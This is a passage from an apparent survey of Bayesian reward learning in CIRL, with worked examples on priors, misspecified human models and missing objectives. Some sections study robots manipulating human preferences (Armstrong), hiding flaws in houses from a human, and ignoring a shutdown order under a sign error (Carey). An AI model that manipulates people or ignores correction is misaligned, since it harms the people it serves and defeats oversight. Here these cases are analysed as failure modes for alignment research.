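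Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this short-sightedness in REVOIR, the system they present in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, which looks one question ahead. REVOIR uses a language model to guess what a user might want, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks the best question only if it is worth more than acting. In a cooking benchmark with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of their hidden preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

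Other systems ask whenever they are uncertain enough. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks when the entropy of its belief, a measure of its uncertainty, exceeds the cost of interrupting multiplied by the logarithm of the number of goals. With two goals and a minimum cost of 0.1, for example, it would stop asking at a confidence of about 98.7 per cent, whether the question concerned a drink or an allergy.

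### Proofs of incomplete learning

In the coffee-or-tea game, only a robot with an extreme prior gets stuck. Economists showed long before CIRL that even a sensible prior doesn't guarantee learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who can charge one of several prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. This is a bandit problem, a repeated choice in which the chooser sees only the result of the option they pick. Rothschild showed that if the seller discounts future profits and has unlimited time, even a seller who follows the best policy may never learn which price is most profitable.

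In a simplified version, a shop earns 0.5 per customer at its low price. At the high price it earns 1 per sale, and either 80 or 20 per cent of customers will buy. The shop initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. With γ = 0.9, its best policy is to try the high price and give up once refusals outnumber sales by two. At that point, the probability it assigns to 80 per cent buying has fallen to 1 in 17, and it stays there because sales at the low price give no information about demand at the high one. Even if 80 per cent of customers would buy, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the shop abandons the high price forever. With γ = 0.99, it gives up only when refusals outnumber sales by three, and the chance falls to 1 in 64.

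*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) proves a more general result for a decision-maker who discounts future rewards over an infinite horizon and can give up some reward now for information. Under general conditions, beliefs converge to a limit, but the limit need not be the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some of these problems and not in others. Beliefs can settle on a mixture of true and false hypotheses only if the actions taken at that belief no longer distinguish between them. In the coffee-or-tea game with γ = 0.9, learning stops in this way at every belief above 99 per cent.

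Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a prior with very wide support can prevent exploration altogether. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and plans perfectly. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. If the agent never deviates, this environment looks exactly like the normal one, so its posterior probability never changes.

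Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, and values are discounted averages on the same scale. If the punishing environment has about 99 per cent of the weight, the agent expects at most about 0.01 from deviating, so it sticks to its policy as long as it expects more than that from following it. In one example, the agent predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy accurately, but not those of the policies it never tries.

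A CIRL robot could have a similar prior over objectives. It might start out nearly certain that the human dislikes questions more than she could dislike any drink, so it would never ask her one. If it can learn only by asking, it will never find out that she doesn't mind questions.

### What keeps evidence coming

The simplest protection is evidence that the robot gets without giving anything up. If the human makes her own drink on Sundays, the robot observes one choice a week, and the earlier calculations about log-odds apply again. But the robot can end these observations by being helpful, because if it makes the drink every day, it no longer sees her choose.

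The human can also volunteer information. Suppose that correcting the robot after a wrong drink lowers her reward by 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the correction is worth 9 to her, because she gets the right drink in every later round. The robot that was 99.5 per cent sure of coffee valued an answer at only 0.05 because it relied on its own belief, which she knows is wrong. Whether she corrects it therefore doesn't depend on its prior, as long as the correction will change its behaviour.

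If the robot expects such corrections, it has less reason to ask. If it doesn't ask, it risks one wrong drink and one correction, an expected loss of 1.1(1 − p), so it should ask only if it is less than about 91 per cent sure, whatever its discount factor. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same effect when they let simulated users correct answers to ambiguous questions. In their test with a small language model, REVOIR was the only method for which the total number of questions and corrections fell when corrections became possible.

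Patience helps in both the drinks game and the shop, because a patient decision-maker has more to gain from an answer. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) credits F. P. Kelly with proving that a standard optimal rule for bandits learns completely when there is no discounting.

Patience can also make the problem worse. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, the agent fears a permanent punishment, which deters it more the further ahead it looks. An agent that cares only about the next reward predicts the bits correctly because later punishment doesn't deter it.

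The remaining protection is for the robot to explore more than its own beliefs justify. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling for agents like AIXI. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This would not help in the coffee-or-tea game, because a robot that acts as if it knew the objective has no reason to ask about it. It would serve tea now and then and observe nothing from doing so. A designer would have to require the robot to ask. One compulsory question at the start reduces the reward by 0.1 and prevents a possible loss of 10. Exploration is much harder to justify when a single experiment can do lasting harm.

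### When the damage comes first

Suppose a robot is tidying a flat while the human is out, and it finds a box of old letters. Throwing the letters away is worth 1 if she doesn't want them and −10 if she does. A robot that is 95 per cent sure she doesn't want them expects 0.45 from throwing them away, so it does. A robot that is 90 per cent sure expects −0.1, so it keeps them. When she comes home, both robots learn from her reaction what she wanted, and they then have the same correct belief. But if she wanted the letters, the robot that threw them away can no longer return them.

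A robot that foresees her return can wait. If the first robot discounts by 1 per cent a day, it values waiting until tomorrow at 0.94, about twice as much as acting now, so the possibility of learning makes it cautious. But a robot that is 99.95 per cent sure still throws the letters away today, because it expects to lose more by waiting a day than by risking a mistake.

Under some definitions of successful learning, this isn't a failure. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) discusses asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's performance to approach the best possible from its current situation. An agent in an inescapable trap meets this standard because no other action would do better. By this standard, the prior of the robot that threw the letters away has washed out.

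Cohen and colleagues also prove that exploring enough to guarantee this kind of optimality is dangerous. An agent that must succeed in every computable environment has to keep trying everything if, as they assume, the true environment never offers nearly perfect rewards forever. With probability 1, any given event then either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

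Their alternative agent, Mentee, explores by deferring to a mentor, who acts in its place. It defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, start from a similar difficulty, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without help. Their agent asks a mentor what to do before it acts in a situation unlike those it has seen. They prove that its average shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks both go to zero.

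The agent starts with no prior knowledge, so no confident prior can stop it from asking about an unfamiliar box of letters. But it needs a reliable measure of similarity, because it may treat a box of letters like a box of old receipts if the two look alike. The guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. The bound on total regret grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the dimension of the space of situations. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

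### Changing what the human wants

A robot's actions may also change the person it is learning from. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, a post on LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong gives the robot a manipulative first move, such as propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. The human will pursue one objective if the robot makes this move and another if it does not. Armstrong argues that the robot in practice chooses her objective and will tend to choose whichever is easier to satisfy.

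Although the game's fixed θ seems to rule out this manipulation, the robot could explain her behaviour by a compound objective, which values one thing if the manipulation has happened and another if it hasn't. To allow this, Armstrong extends the reward to whole histories, since in the original game it depends only on the current state and actions. Formally, the robot is then still learning a fixed θ, and it manipulates her because it believes this is the best way to satisfy the compound objective.

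Suppose the human likes espresso, but her machine is unreliable, so the robot can achieve a total of only 6 for her. If it spent a week persuading her to prefer instant coffee, it could achieve 10. If the compound objective counts both drinks on the same scale, the robot persuades her. If it counts instant coffee at half that scale, persuasion is worth only 5 and the robot leaves her alone. As in the caffeine example, the robot can't learn which scale is right by observing her, even if she is perfectly rational. If these are the only two possibilities, the robot persuades her whenever its prior gives the first a probability above 20 per cent. Armstrong notes that adding a constant to one of the two parts of the compound reward has the same kind of effect. Such a constant was harmless when it applied to every policy equally, but here the robot receives it only if it manipulates her or only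 if it doesn't, depending on which part includes the constant.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes the worry more precise. It treats learning as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history. The rule is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. The rule is uninfluenceable if following it amounts to learning a fact about the environment that the agent's actions don't affect. Every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable, but some unriggable rules can still be influenced.

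The main example is a child choosing between careers in banking and medicine, who adopts whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is easier and earns a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent is independently equally likely to recommend banking or medicine, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. The chance of hearing "banker" is the same whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career.

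Riggable learning can also lead an agent to avoid information it could get without losing reward. In one experiment, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asks, its reward function weights the two careers equally. It therefore avoids both parents and goes straight for the money, which earns 4.9 under its own reward function and −0.1 under the correct one. A robot that uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about a fixed objective would never avoid such information.

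This suggests a reply to Armstrong's argument. If persuasion makes the human ask for instant coffee whatever she wanted before, then in a correct human model her request is equally likely under every objective. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the robot's belief doesn't change. The robot gains nothing by persuading her and loses the evidence that her unprompted choices would have provided. Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example, in which people tell an agent to maximize the reward they would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what they would have written.

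The reply works if the robot's prior excludes compound objectives and its human model correctly identifies which actions manipulate the human. Armstrong answers in the post that a robot able to classify all its manipulative actions would never have had the problem. The robot also can't learn the classification from behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits both a manipulated human and one who has the compound objective. He considers adjusting the prior so that both halves of a compound objective have comparable value, which would remove the incentive to manipulate. But any ordinary objective can also be rewritten as a compound one, so the robot would need to know which descriptions are natural. A preference for simple explanations may not be enough. If a robot injected someone with heroin, the hypothesis that she wants only opioids would be much simpler than an accurate account of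 what she wanted before.

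## What if the robot is wrong about how people choose?

The robot's log-odds drift toward the truth if the human acts with the probabilities that its model predicts, but no robot has a perfect model of people. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where the posterior goes when the model is wrong. Write q(a) for the probability with which the human really takes action a. For independent observations and under fairly mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the objectives that minimize

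K(θ) = Σ q(a) · log [q(a) / π(a | θ)]

which is the KL divergence from her actual behaviour to the behaviour that the model predicts for θ. If the model is correct, K is zero at her true objective. If it is wrong, some other objective may have the smallest K, and the robot becomes certain of that one. The prior washes out in both cases, provided that it gives the closest objective some weight.

### A habit that looks like a preference

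Suppose the human prefers tea to coffee. But the coffee is at the front of the cupboard and she is half asleep, so on 60 per cent of mornings she makes coffee and regrets it. The robot considers two possible objectives, one that values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, and one that reverses these values. It assumes she is a Boltzmann human with β = 2, who would make the drink she prefers on 88 per cent of mornings.

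Each coffee adds 2 nats to the log-odds of the coffee objective and each tea subtracts 2, so the log-odds rise by an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 nats per morning. In Berk's terms, K is 0.25 for coffee and 0.65 for tea. A robot that starts out 99.9 per cent sure of the correct objective, tea, reaches even odds after about 17 mornings and is 99 per cent sure of coffee after about 29. A robot that starts at a million to one in favour of tea reaches even odds after about 35, so a correct prior washes out as easily as an incorrect one.

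A wrong model doesn't always do harm. If she made coffee by mistake on 30 per cent of mornings, instead of the 12 per cent the model assumes, the log-odds would still move toward tea, but at an average of 0.8 nats per morning instead of the 1.5 the robot expects. The robot ends up with the wrong objective only if she makes coffee by mistake more than half the time. At exactly half, the log-odds wander with no average drift. After 100 mornings they have a standard deviation of 20 nats, so the robot is usually almost certain of one drink or the other by chance.

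The robot could notice that something is wrong. It expects a human who wants coffee to make it about 26 times in 29 mornings, and this one has made it about 17 times, nearly five standard deviations too few. But the robot loses this warning if it also considers an objective that values coffee at just 0.2 more than tea, because that objective predicts her behaviour almost exactly. K is then practically zero for a false objective, and checking the robot's predictions doesn't reveal the error.

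### When the robot assumes optimal play

In a CIRL game, the obvious way to model the human is to assume that she plays her side optimally. The robot may be able to predict what she will really do and still interpret it as optimal play. A colloquium series at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, discussed CIRL among other proposals. Participants devised three games in which this interpretation goes wrong, even though the robot understands the world and its prior assigns positive probability to the best available objective. They thought that noise or a slight bias in the human does not cause this problem, but that other kinds of irrationality do.

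In one game, a robot builds houses, and the human approves each house or has it torn down. If the robot builds openly, the house is flawless 80 per cent of the time. The robot can also hide any flaws, which always works. An openly built house is worth 10 if she approves it, and any house she rejects is worth 0. The robot doesn't know how she feels about manipulation. Under one possible objective, approving a house with hidden flaws is worth −100, because the house is dangerous. Under the other, it is worth 11, because she likes manipulation.

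An optimal human who hated manipulation would reject every such house. The robot therefore sees hiding flaws as a safe experiment that earns either 11 or nothing and reveals her objective. Building openly earns 8 on average. A robot that considers the two objectives equally likely and expects to keep building houses should try the experiment if its discount factor is above 0.625.

The real human can't see the hidden flaws, so she approves. The robot becomes certain that she likes manipulation and hides flaws from then on, even though each house is worth −100 to her. If its model of her were correct, the robot would know that she approves under either objective, so her approval would not change its belief. It would expect −44.5 from hiding flaws and would build openly.

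In another game, the human wants to solve a puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The robot assumes that someone who wanted the solution would find it, so when she gives up, it infers that she doesn't want it. For example, suppose the robot assumes that a person who wants the solution has a 90 per cent chance of finding it alone, and anyone else has a 10 per cent chance. Each failure multiplies the odds that she wants it by 1/9. A robot that was 99 per cent sure she wanted to solve puzzles is only 12 per cent sure after three failures. If giving a hint has any downside, the robot never offers one, because on its assumptions she wouldn't need it.

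The remaining game concerns circular preferences. Offered two options at a time, the human takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, she takes A, B and C in the proportions 1 : 2 : 3. The robot gives equal probability to two objectives. A is worth 0 under both, while B is worth 10 and C is worth 5 under one, and the reverse under the other. Offering all three options reduces the reward by 1. The robot expects 10 from offering B and C, 9 from offering all three, and 7.5 from either pair that includes A. It therefore offers B and C, sees her take B, and updates strongly toward the objective under which B is worth more. If it had kept offering all three, it would have seen her take C more often than B and come to favour the other objective. No reward function over the three options fits all her choices, so it isn't obvious what the robot should learn, but that shouldn't depend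 on a small penalty for offering a third option.

One repair is to use the robot's actual predictions of the human's behavior in Bayes' rule, instead of assuming optimal play. This would work in the first two games if the predictions were right. But applying Bayes' rule requires predicting how she would act under every objective, including those she doesn't have, and watching her can show only how she acts under the one she does have. This is another form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

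### How wrong can the model be?

Researchers disagree about how much error a robot can tolerate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies rewards that a learner infers by maximum likelihood, without a prior, so its results are relevant to what a robot infers from the evidence once any prior has washed out.

A discouraging theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any finite set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and under every reward, and yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. In one example, the human picks a number between 0 and 1, and her objective makes either high or low numbers better. A person who wants low numbers hugely overvalues the numbers in a tiny range near 1. If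 the robot's only observation falls in that range, it infers that she wants high numbers.

The blind spots in the proof fall exactly where the data are, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely for real biases. Their second theorem rules this out by requiring the real and assumed policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour, averaged over the states the human visits, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Even simple tasks can violate the condition. On a three-by-three grid in the paper, moving up is optimal when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

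For particular biases, they also bound the divergence itself. If the human has false beliefs about how the world responds to her actions, the divergence is at most proportional to the error in those beliefs. But the constant of proportionality is 100,000 with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their gridworlds. The theorem therefore guarantees that better models tighten the bound, but not that a fairly good model is good enough.

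The experiments are more encouraging. In three gridworlds, the learner tried to infer the value of a goal from simulated humans who underestimated the 30 per cent chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In the game Lunar Lander, it had to infer the location of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues collected play from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a policy to imitate them. They then gradually shifted the learner's model of the player from near-optimal play toward this imitation. The inferred location became more accurate as the model improved, and no small error in the model produced a terrible estimate. But the learner had to infer only one number in each task, and the theory assumes that the data identify a single reward.

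Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the opposite conclusion, that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because doubling a reward changes its parameters a lot without changing which policies are better, while a tiny reward and its negative have close parameters but rank all policies in opposite orders. Their measure, a STARC metric, removes shaping and shifts of reward between possible next states, then scales both rewards to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite orders.

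A small calculation suggests how both papers can be right. Suppose coffee is worth 0.04 more than tea to the human, so a Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that she chooses coffee on 51 per cent of mornings, but a slight habit brings the real figure down to 49 per cent. The KL divergence between the predicted and actual choices is only 0.0008 nats, yet the robot infers that tea is worth 0.04 more. This is an error of only 0.08 in one parameter by Hong and colleagues' measure, but the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's, because the ranking is reversed. If she hardly cares what she drinks, the mistake hardly matters. But if she chooses almost evenly between two medicines because she can't tell them apart, and one is much better for her, the same mistake could be serious.

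*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate (2022), gives an exact test for which errors are tolerable. The test assumes unlimited data and a model of the human that, if correct, would recover a reward equivalent to hers, for instance one that ranks all policies in the same order. An error is tolerable if and only if the human behaves as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to her own.

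A wrong β passes this test because it only rescales the inferred reward, but the tea drinker who makes coffee out of habit fails it, since her behaviour matches what the robot's model predicts for someone who prefers coffee.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated several kinds of irrational human in random environments and a driving task. They inferred each human's reward using either the correct model of the irrationality or a Boltzmann model with β = 10. Using the wrong model reduced accuracy far more than changing the kind of irrationality did, and some irrationalities improved inference when the robot knew about them. In one gridworld, a short-sighted human walks to the reward at the bottom because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see the one at the top. A robot using the Boltzmann model infers that the top reward can't be much larger.

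### Options she never considered

A robot can also be wrong about what the human was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. The robot assumes she saw both and infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

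If she noticed only one pack, her purchase is no evidence of her tastes, because she would have bought it under any objective. But suppose a Boltzmann robot with β = 2 thinks she chose between two packs, and that the one she bought is worth 1 and the other 0 under the flashy-packaging objective, with the values reversed under the alternative. Each trip then multiplies the robot's odds on the flashy-packaging objective by 7.4. If it starts at 999 to 1 against that objective, it is about 75 per cent sure of it after four trips.

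Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind in four 20-by-20 gridworlds with patches of lava. A simulated human demonstrated the best path from her own set of options. The robot started from a uniform prior over the penalties for lava and time, and interpreted the path as a choice from a different set. For each kind of error, the researchers drew six random pairs of option sets per gridworld. Regret is how much less reward the robot got than one that knew the human's real options, so negative regret means the error helped.

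| Could the human choose the best path? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she doesn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she doesn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In the worst cases, the human has only bad options and picks the least bad. The robot assumes she could have chosen many better paths and none of the worse ones. Her choice therefore looks like the worst available, and the robot concludes that she wants as much lava and as long a walk as possible.

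The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the human's set with the robot's turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel on average if the human would choose the same path from either set and every pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. Real biases may not be balanced in this way. In a fifth gridworld, the human considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. She therefore had to cross lava that she could have avoided by never finishing, and the robot's regret was 0.666.

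They suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming a large set of options. That makes the case in the last row of the table less likely, but it doesn't help the shopper, since her robot's mistake was to assume an option she hadn't noticed. The advice reduces the risk of rare disasters but makes small errors more frequent.

### Means mistaken for ends

People often choose something because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats them only for her health.

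They show how much harm this confusion can do in an environment with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability ε per step and reaches an intermediate state worth −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal worth M. From the goal, it returns to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

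With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, the best policy always moves on. Each round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted mixture of the true reward and the value of each state, which includes what the agent can expect to earn later. The intermediate state has a high value because the goal comes next. By the paper's definitions, once value makes up just over 2 per cent of the mixture, the policy that maximizes the learned reward stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, about 0.2 per cent is enough.

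Potential-based shaping would later subtract the bonus for progress, but here the agent collects it at every step for as long as it stays.

Reward learning can produce the mixture by itself. A common method asks people to compare short pieces of behaviour and assumes that they count only the rewards within each piece. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the state where the piece ends. They prove that if people compare single steps, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data this method learns the value function instead of the reward, up to a constant. Because the wrong model fits the choices perfectly, more data only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong reward.

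Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in earlier experiments with Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. Their theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example, and they doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of this kind. They expect problems when valuable goals are hard to revisit and the steps toward them are easy to repeat.

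### A human who is still learning

CIRL assumes that the human knows θ. Chan's (2017) thesis, *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, drops this assumption. The human learns her reward by experiencing it, while the robot sees only what she does. In the thesis's main example, the human likes either tea or coffee but doesn't yet know which. The right drink gives her a reward of 1, minus 0.1 if she makes it herself.

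If she knew her preference, the robot should watch her for a day and then make the same drink every morning. But if she doesn't know it, her first choice is a guess, and a robot that always copies it earns her an average of 0.5 a day. On her own, she could get 0.9 a day once she knew what she liked. The best robot makes a drink for her to try on the first day, lets her choose on the second, and copies that choice afterwards, which earns her 1 a day.

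*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) generalizes this to a choice among several options, or arms, with uncertain rewards. In each round the human suggests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and only the human sees the reward. If she already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can keep its expected total loss below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts, by pulling the arm she has suggested most often. With two arms and a human who suggests the better one 80 per cent of the time, the expected loss is at most five times the difference between the arms' average rewards.

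The same robot can fail forever with a human who is learning. Suppose she always suggests the arm that has done best so far. If the better arm does badly early on, she switches to the other one, the robot starts to copy her, and neither ever tries the better arm again. The robot can prevent this by continuing to try every arm itself, less and less often. Chan and colleagues prove that this eventually brings the average loss to zero if her most frequent suggestion is the arm with the best record so far.

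In their simulations, the game had four arms, and the robot started with a uniform prior over how often each one paid out. After five suggestions from a learning human, a robot that assumed she already knew the best arm often had a worse estimate of the payout rates than its prior. This happened with three of the five kinds of learner. For a human who usually suggests the arm with the best record, the log-density at the true rates was 0 under the prior, 0.49 with the correct model of her choices and −0.23 with the wrong one. In such a case, it would be better if the prior did not wash out.

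The next table shows how much the robot's help changed the human's total reward over 50 rounds.

| How the human learns | Robot models her learning correctly | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the arm with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours uncertain arms, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
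| Near-optimal (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Someone who stays after a win and switches after a loss never settles on the best arm by herself, but she was the easiest to help because the robot could infer from each suggestion whether the last pull had won. The robot slightly hurt the near-optimal learner even when it had the correct model, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the robot. All the humans were simulated, and they acknowledge that real people may learn differently.

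The bandit still has a fixed θ, but at first neither the human nor the robot knows it, so the robot can't learn more about θ than the human has learned and shown through her choices. If experience changes what she likes instead of revealing it, there is no single θ for the robot's posterior to converge to. A robot that keeps treating θ as fixed will give her old choices as much weight as her recent ones.

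### Better models and slower updates

Designers can try to improve the human model by including people's excessive discounting of the future or their attitudes to risk, or by learning the model from data. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe both approaches in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases and rewards in separate steps, but met serious practical difficulties. Learning both at once from the same behaviour brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. Mandyam and colleagues' method avoids this by training on people with known objectives, but such people are hard to find. Skalse and Abate expect some misspecification to remain in all but very narrow domains.

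A robot can also keep several human models and update its beliefs about them along with the objective. Suppose the robot in the tea example gives a 10 per cent probability to a habit model, in which the human makes coffee on 60 per cent of mornings whatever she prefers. This model predicts her behaviour best, so by about the fourth morning the robot considers it the most likely explanation. Under the habit model, her choices carry no information about which drink she prefers. A robot that began 99.9 per cent sure she prefers tea therefore ends up 99.9 per cent sure of it, and the same holds for coffee. Adding the correct model stops the robot from mistaking her habit for evidence of her preference, but the prior now lasts until the robot finds another kind of evidence, for instance by asking her. If the robot also considers an objective under which coffee is worth 0.2 more than tea, that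 objective explains her choices about as well as the habit model does, so the prior determines which explanation the robot favours.

Tempering is a cruder remedy that doesn't require the designer to know what is wrong with the model. The robot raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before updating:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π(a | s, θ)^η

Each observation then adds η times its usual amount to the log-odds, so the prior lasts 1/η times as long. With η = 0.1, the robot that was 99.9 per cent sure of tea reaches even odds after about 173 mornings instead of 17. In this example, tempering has the same effect as lowering the assumed β from 2 to 0.2, which means assuming that the human chooses much more erratically.

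Tempering by a constant η doesn't change which objective has the smallest K, so the robot still ends up certain of coffee. It gets there more slowly, which helps if better evidence arrives in the meantime. Tempering can also correct for counting the same evidence twice. If the human picks a drink on Monday and repeats it all week without thinking, her seven choices carry only as much information as one, so η = 1/7 weights them correctly.

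A small η slows learning when the robot's model of the human is correct. In the earlier example, where the human makes the telling choice 80 per cent of the time, a robot with η = 0.1 needs about 360 observations instead of 36 to overcome prior odds of 999 to 1 against the truth.

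## What if the true objective is not among the robot's hypotheses?

However slowly a robot learns, it can still reach the true objective if its prior gives that objective some probability. If the prior is zero, Bayes' rule gives

b′(θ*) = π(a | s, θ*) · 0 / Σ π(a | s, θ̃) · b(θ̃) = 0

and every later observation gives zero again. In log-odds, the prior contributes minus infinity, which no finite sum of evidence can offset.

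A tiny positive prior on the true objective only delays learning. At the earlier rate of 0.193 nats of evidence per observation, even a robot that initially gives that objective a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰ reaches even odds after about 1,200 observations.

As with a wrong human model, the robot usually settles on whichever hypothesis best predicts the human's behaviour. A Boltzmann model makes it hard to notice that the true objective is missing, because it gives every action some probability and so lets the robot attribute any behaviour to noise.

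### How an objective gets left out

Designers usually exclude the true objective by accident, when they decide how the robot will represent objectives. Many systems describe a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from a laptop. Leaving out a feature has the same effect as being certain its weight is zero. A robot arm whose features don't include distance from people can't learn that someone dislikes having hot coffee carried over her lap.

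The robot can also consider the right features but use the wrong formula. Suppose the human likes her tea at 60 degrees, and the robot assumes that her reward is some weight times the temperature. If the weight is positive, the hottest cup is best, and if it is negative, the coldest is. Offered cups at 40, 60 and 80 degrees, she takes the middle one every time. No weight ranks that cup above both of the others, and the weight that fits her choices best is zero. The robot therefore concludes that she doesn't care about temperature, even though she consistently prefers 60 degrees.

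A coding error can also exclude the true objective from the robot's hypotheses. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a game in which a single wrong sign does this.

### A sign error

In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human recommends an action, and the robot then makes its own choice. The robot has the right formula for the risky action's value with 90 per cent probability, and otherwise has 2 + 52θ.

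A robot with the right formula learns θ from her recommendation and follows it. A robot with the wrong formula expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54, depending on θ. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she does. Her recommendation doesn't change its belief about θ either. Under the wrong formula, recommending the safe action would be a mistake at either value of θ, so the robot treats it as a slip equally likely under both.

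If θ is 0, the faulty robot happens to be right. In 5 per cent of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. Those games contribute −2.5 to the expected value, and the other 95 per cent can't make up for this because no game earns more than 2. If she always recommends the better action, her expected value is −1.05, compared with 1.5 if the formula were always right. Carey also lets her order a shutdown, but the faulty robot ignores that order for the same reason.

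Carey argues that if the true objective is not among a robot's hypotheses, its posterior will not converge toward the true value, and that an erroneous prior can cause the same problems. In the game, the robot considers both values of θ but no reward function in which the risky action is worth −50, so even a correct belief about θ would not help.

A wrong prior is as bad only if it gives the true objective zero probability. Suppose the robot has the right formula but gives θ = 1 a probability of one in a million, and assumes that the human recommends at random 0.5 per cent of the time. It should play safe once its probability for θ = 1 exceeds 1 in 52. One recommendation to play safe multiplies the odds by about 400, raising the probability only to about 1 in 2,500, so the robot takes the risk. If it had received a second recommendation before acting, the probability would have risen to about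 14 per cent and the robot would have played safe.

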